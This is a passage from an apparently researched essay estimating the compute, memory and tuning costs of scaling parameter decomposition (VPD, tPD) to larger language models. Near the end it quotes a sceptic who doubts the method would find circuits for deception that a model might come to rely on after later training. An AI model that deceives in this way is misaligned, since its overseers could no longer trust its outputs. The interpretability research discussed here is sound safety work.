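Two short prompts are a very easy case for such a network. The network also processes each position separately, so it cannot use later tokens as VPD's transformer can. Bushnaq and colleagues used several simpler networks of this kind in earlier versions of their method before settling on a transformer. They expect to need a larger importance network for larger models.

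They also think a more sophisticated architecture could predict causal importances more accurately. This might reduce compute indirectly, for example if training needed fewer steps, but better predictions could just as well require a larger network.

#### The search for damaging masks

Each mask update uses about as much compute as 13 passes through the target model, so a search that found equally damaging masks with one update instead of three would reduce total compute by 23%. The reduction would be much greater if a deep model otherwise needed 24 updates.

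Bushnaq and colleagues call their current search relatively primitive and suggest concentrating it on the combinations of subcomponents most likely to matter. The importance network already produces a list of the subcomponents needed at each token position. Instead of adjusting every mask separately, the search could switch on or off whole lists taken from other positions in the batch. For example, if one position needs 200 subcomponents to complete a web address, a single number could control all 200 at a position in a cookery text. Each update would take the same amount of compute but change many masks together.

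Merging explanations of several inputs also produces these combinations, so passing this test would support VPD's main claim. A search limited to such lists could miss failures outside them, so a final check would still need the unrestricted search. The idea is a proposal for future work.

Starting the search late is easier to implement. Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced the adversarial loss after 80% of a two-prompt run on the four-layer model, and after 20% for the 12-layer model and for CSS code. They do not explain the change, but it suggests that a long delay may not suit larger models or broader data. A late start would also give a full decomposition less time to correct any dependence on unimportant subcomponents being half on.

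#### The masked model

Halving the number of slots was safe on the four-layer model, and dividing them unevenly among the layers would probably be more efficient. VPD gave every layer the same number, but layer 0 ended up with more than four times as many live subcomponents as layer 1. A short exploratory run could help set a separate number for each layer. It is unknown whether larger models need more slots relative to their width.

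Each pass could also compute only some of the subcomponents, but skipping all the unimportant ones every time would defeat the purpose of the combination test.

Two kinds of combination would take much less compute. If nearly all the unimportant subcomponents are off, the program only has to apply the ones that remain. If nearly all are fully on, it can apply the original matrix and subtract the few that are off or partly off. For example, a pass that changes 10% of the slots would take

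1 + 0.1 × 4.28 ≈ 1.4 target passes instead of 4.28.

Masks that are neither mostly 0 nor mostly 1 take the most compute, and VPD's random masks are of this kind. Drawing masks near those two extremes instead could save compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey used all-or-nothing draws in the CSS run, though not to save compute. But training only on the extremes could leave errors for masks in between, just as training on half-on masks left errors at the extremes. The search for damaging masks would also have to stay near the extremes to take less compute.

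Another practical difficulty is that GPUs are fast when they do the same multiplication for many tokens, but here each token would need a different set of subcomponents. Using the same set for a whole text would avoid this but would test fewer combinations per step. Using the original matrices wherever no mask applies raises the same difficulty.

#### More GPUs

Splitting the work over many GPUs shortens the run but doesn't reduce the total compute. If communication between the GPUs took no time, 64 H100s running at 40% of their peak throughput would decompose the 6.4-billion-weight model on 13.1 billion tokens in a little over eight days.

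Such a run would need about 40 GPUs with 80 GB each for memory alone, before counting the target model or any intermediate results. The importance network and the subcomponents contain 150 billion numbers, which take up 2.4 TB with their gradients and Adam's averages. With VPD's batch size and separate sources at every position, the search would take another 0.9 TB. Sharing the sources among the texts in a batch would remove most of this 0.9 TB, but the importance network would still need about 2 TB.

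The same proportions become hard to sustain at frontier scale. A model that used a trillion weights on every token would need an importance network of 19 trillion weights. The networks being trained would take up about 370 TB of memory, as much as more than 4,600 such GPUs have.

#### Shorter runs

Reducing the number of tokens would lower every term. The only tested way to do this is to explain less of the model, as tPD does. Before the tPD paper came out, Bushnaq and colleagues had suggested reducing compute by decomposing the model on a subset of the data. They also propose decomposing only the weight changes from fine-tuning, which would limit the task to what the model learned in that stage.

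Vigouroux and Sharkey hope that targeted runs can also help with full decompositions. Researchers could use them to test settings more quickly and to learn facts about the model that a full decomposition should reproduce. At 7% of the compute of a full run, as in the CSS run, 20 trial runs would use as much as 1.4 full runs. These trials only help if settings that work for a narrow target also work for the whole model. Starting a full decomposition from a targeted run's subcomponents could be harder, because a narrow target merges mechanisms that the full decomposition would have to separate.

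The blogger guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, suggests starting from the original weights instead of random vectors. The argument concerns the gated MLPs in the Llama family of language models. Their output is

Σ_i p_i × SiLU(u_i · x) × (v_i · x)

where x is the incoming list of activations and p_i, u_i and v_i are vectors of weights. SiLU(z) equals z × σ(z), and σ(z) is always between 0 and 1, so one can rewrite the sum as

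Σ_i σ(u_i · x) × p_i × (u_i · x) × (v_i · x).

Each term is now a simple piece multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, much like a subcomponent and its causal importance. Training could start from these partly separated pieces and would only have to improve the separation. To make room for more mechanisms than the MLP has units, guydar would copy each unit several times, scale the copies down so their sum stays the same, and add noise so they can develop differently.

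As guydar stresses, none of this has been tested. The closest evidence in the post is that starting sparse autoencoders from samples of the training data sped up training by about 10%. guydar expects a larger speedup from starting with the original weights, because everything the MLP can output is a combination of them. But the gates are a poor substitute for causal importances at the start, because σ(0) is 0.5, so a unit with no input is half on. The pieces also come from a related function that includes products of activations, so they are not rank-one parts of a single matrix.

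A simpler version would work with VPD. The widening matrix in each of the target model's MLPs feeds 3,072 neurons, and VPD has 3,072 subcomponent slots for it, so each slot could start with one neuron's weights. The subcomponents would then sum exactly to the matrix. VPD already gets close to that sum with 400 warm-up steps that take very little compute, so the change would save much compute only if neurons were a better starting point for finding the mechanisms. It could also make training settle on the neurons and miss mechanisms spread over several of them.

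### Tuning without a known answer

The formula covers one run with good settings, and finding those settings takes further runs. Bushnaq and colleagues usually adjust six for each new model:

- the weight on the importance minimality loss;
- the learning rate;
- the learning rate of the search for damaging masks;
- the weight on the frequency minimality loss;
- the number of slots;
- the penalty on the delta components.

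The first three need the most work. Trying every combination of three values for each would take 27 runs. For the 6.4-billion-weight model, those runs would cost about $1 million, even if each needed only 13.1 billion tokens.

A careful researcher would need fewer runs. The suggested recipe is to set the frequency weight at half the importance weight, and to raise the delta penalty in steps of ten until the sum of the subcomponents reproduces the output almost exactly. The researcher could also spot some bad runs early. L0 starts high in every run and falls during training, but the importance minimality loss gives an earlier indication of where L0 will end up. However, the settings interact. A higher frequency weight may require a lower importance weight, and the best learning rate for the search depends on the main learning rate.

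The tPD experiments give some idea of how much settings change between models. For the same two prompts, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a learning rate five times as high on the 12-layer model as on the four-layer one. They also used half the batch size and started the adversarial loss earlier. The CSS run needed a different schedule for the importance minimality loss, and they found adding another reconstruction loss helpful.

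Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the importance network to predict, for each subcomponent, how much accuracy one would have to give up to leave it out. A single decomposition could then provide both a short, rough account of the model and a longer, more accurate one, so researchers would no longer need a separate run for each weight on the importance minimality loss. Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet built such a network.

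It is harder to decide which run succeeded. Without known mechanisms to compare with, researchers rely mainly on two measures, and a decomposition of a large model could do well on both and still have the wrong components. One measure is the reconstruction loss under damaging masks. The other is L0, the number of active subcomponents, which should be far below the rank of the matrices. VPD's average L0 of 205 comes to fewer than nine subcomponents per matrix, compared with ranks of up to 768.

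In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey described two signs that a network has been split too finely. The reconstruction loss gets much worse, and many causal importances fall between 0 and 1 instead of close to either value. These signs help rule out bad settings, but they leave a range of possible decompositions, and Sharkey doubts that any one of them is simply correct. He also said that larger language models might split into parts whose rank is too high for people to understand. If a large run produced such parts, it would be hard to tell whether the settings were poor or the model has no simpler parts.

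Some of the work after training grows faster than the model. VPD's optional grouping step starts with each live subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, ranking all the remaining pairs each time. The four-layer model starts with about 50 million pairs. If the number of live subcomponents grew in proportion to the slots, the 6.4-billion-weight model would start with 90 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable. Grouping may be more important in deeper models, where mechanisms can span many layers.

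### Is the method ready for larger models?

VPD's inventors announced that the approach was more or less ready for use at scale. Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey called scaling it to large models "a costly and risky endeavor". Sharkey helped develop both methods, so the two assessments come partly from the same person.

The VPD paper is more cautious than the announcement. It predicts that parameter decomposition will need further improvement as researchers apply it to larger models and discover unforeseen problems. In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire also says the technique will likely need further iteration, but expects future versions to resemble VPD.

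On cost alone, the optimistic view is defensible for models with a few billion weights. A large AI company could afford a run at $39,000 or even $1.5 million, and the remedies above could lower both figures. The estimates support this view much less for frontier models, where the importance network alone would be larger than any network the method has been used to explain.

Decomposing larger models could well expose new problems with the method, and solving each one would require experiments that take far more compute. Bushnaq and colleagues presented SPD in 2025 as removing barriers to decomposing larger models. But when the method was extended from SPD's toy networks to VPD's language model, which has about 280 times as many weights, random masks failed, and VPD added an adversarial loss, a new importance network and a new simplicity loss. Going from 28 million to 6.4 billion weights would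 be another increase of about 230 times.

One sceptical reader of the VPD announcement doubted that the approach would reach the mechanisms that matter most for safety, because it relies on each part being needed on only a small share of tokens. Circuits for deception might rarely be active while a model learns from ordinary text, but they could be active much more often after later training if the model came to rely on them. The reader also doubted that transformers are sparse enough in general, though small ones might still be fully explainable in sparse terms.

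Bushnaq and colleagues' partial answer is the pair of attention subcomponents that the model uses at almost every position. In theory, the losses should also separate two circuits that are both active often, but the researchers do not know whether training would do this in practice. If training fails to separate such circuits more often in larger models, more compute for the same method may not help.

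Fully decomposing the 12-layer model that Vigouroux and Sharkey used would be a useful step before attempting a model with billions of weights. By the same count, with VPD's proportions and 13.1 billion tokens, it would take about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 180 GPU-hours, and cost roughly $540. At that price, researchers could repeat the run with different numbers of tokens and mask updates to measure how both need to grow with depth.
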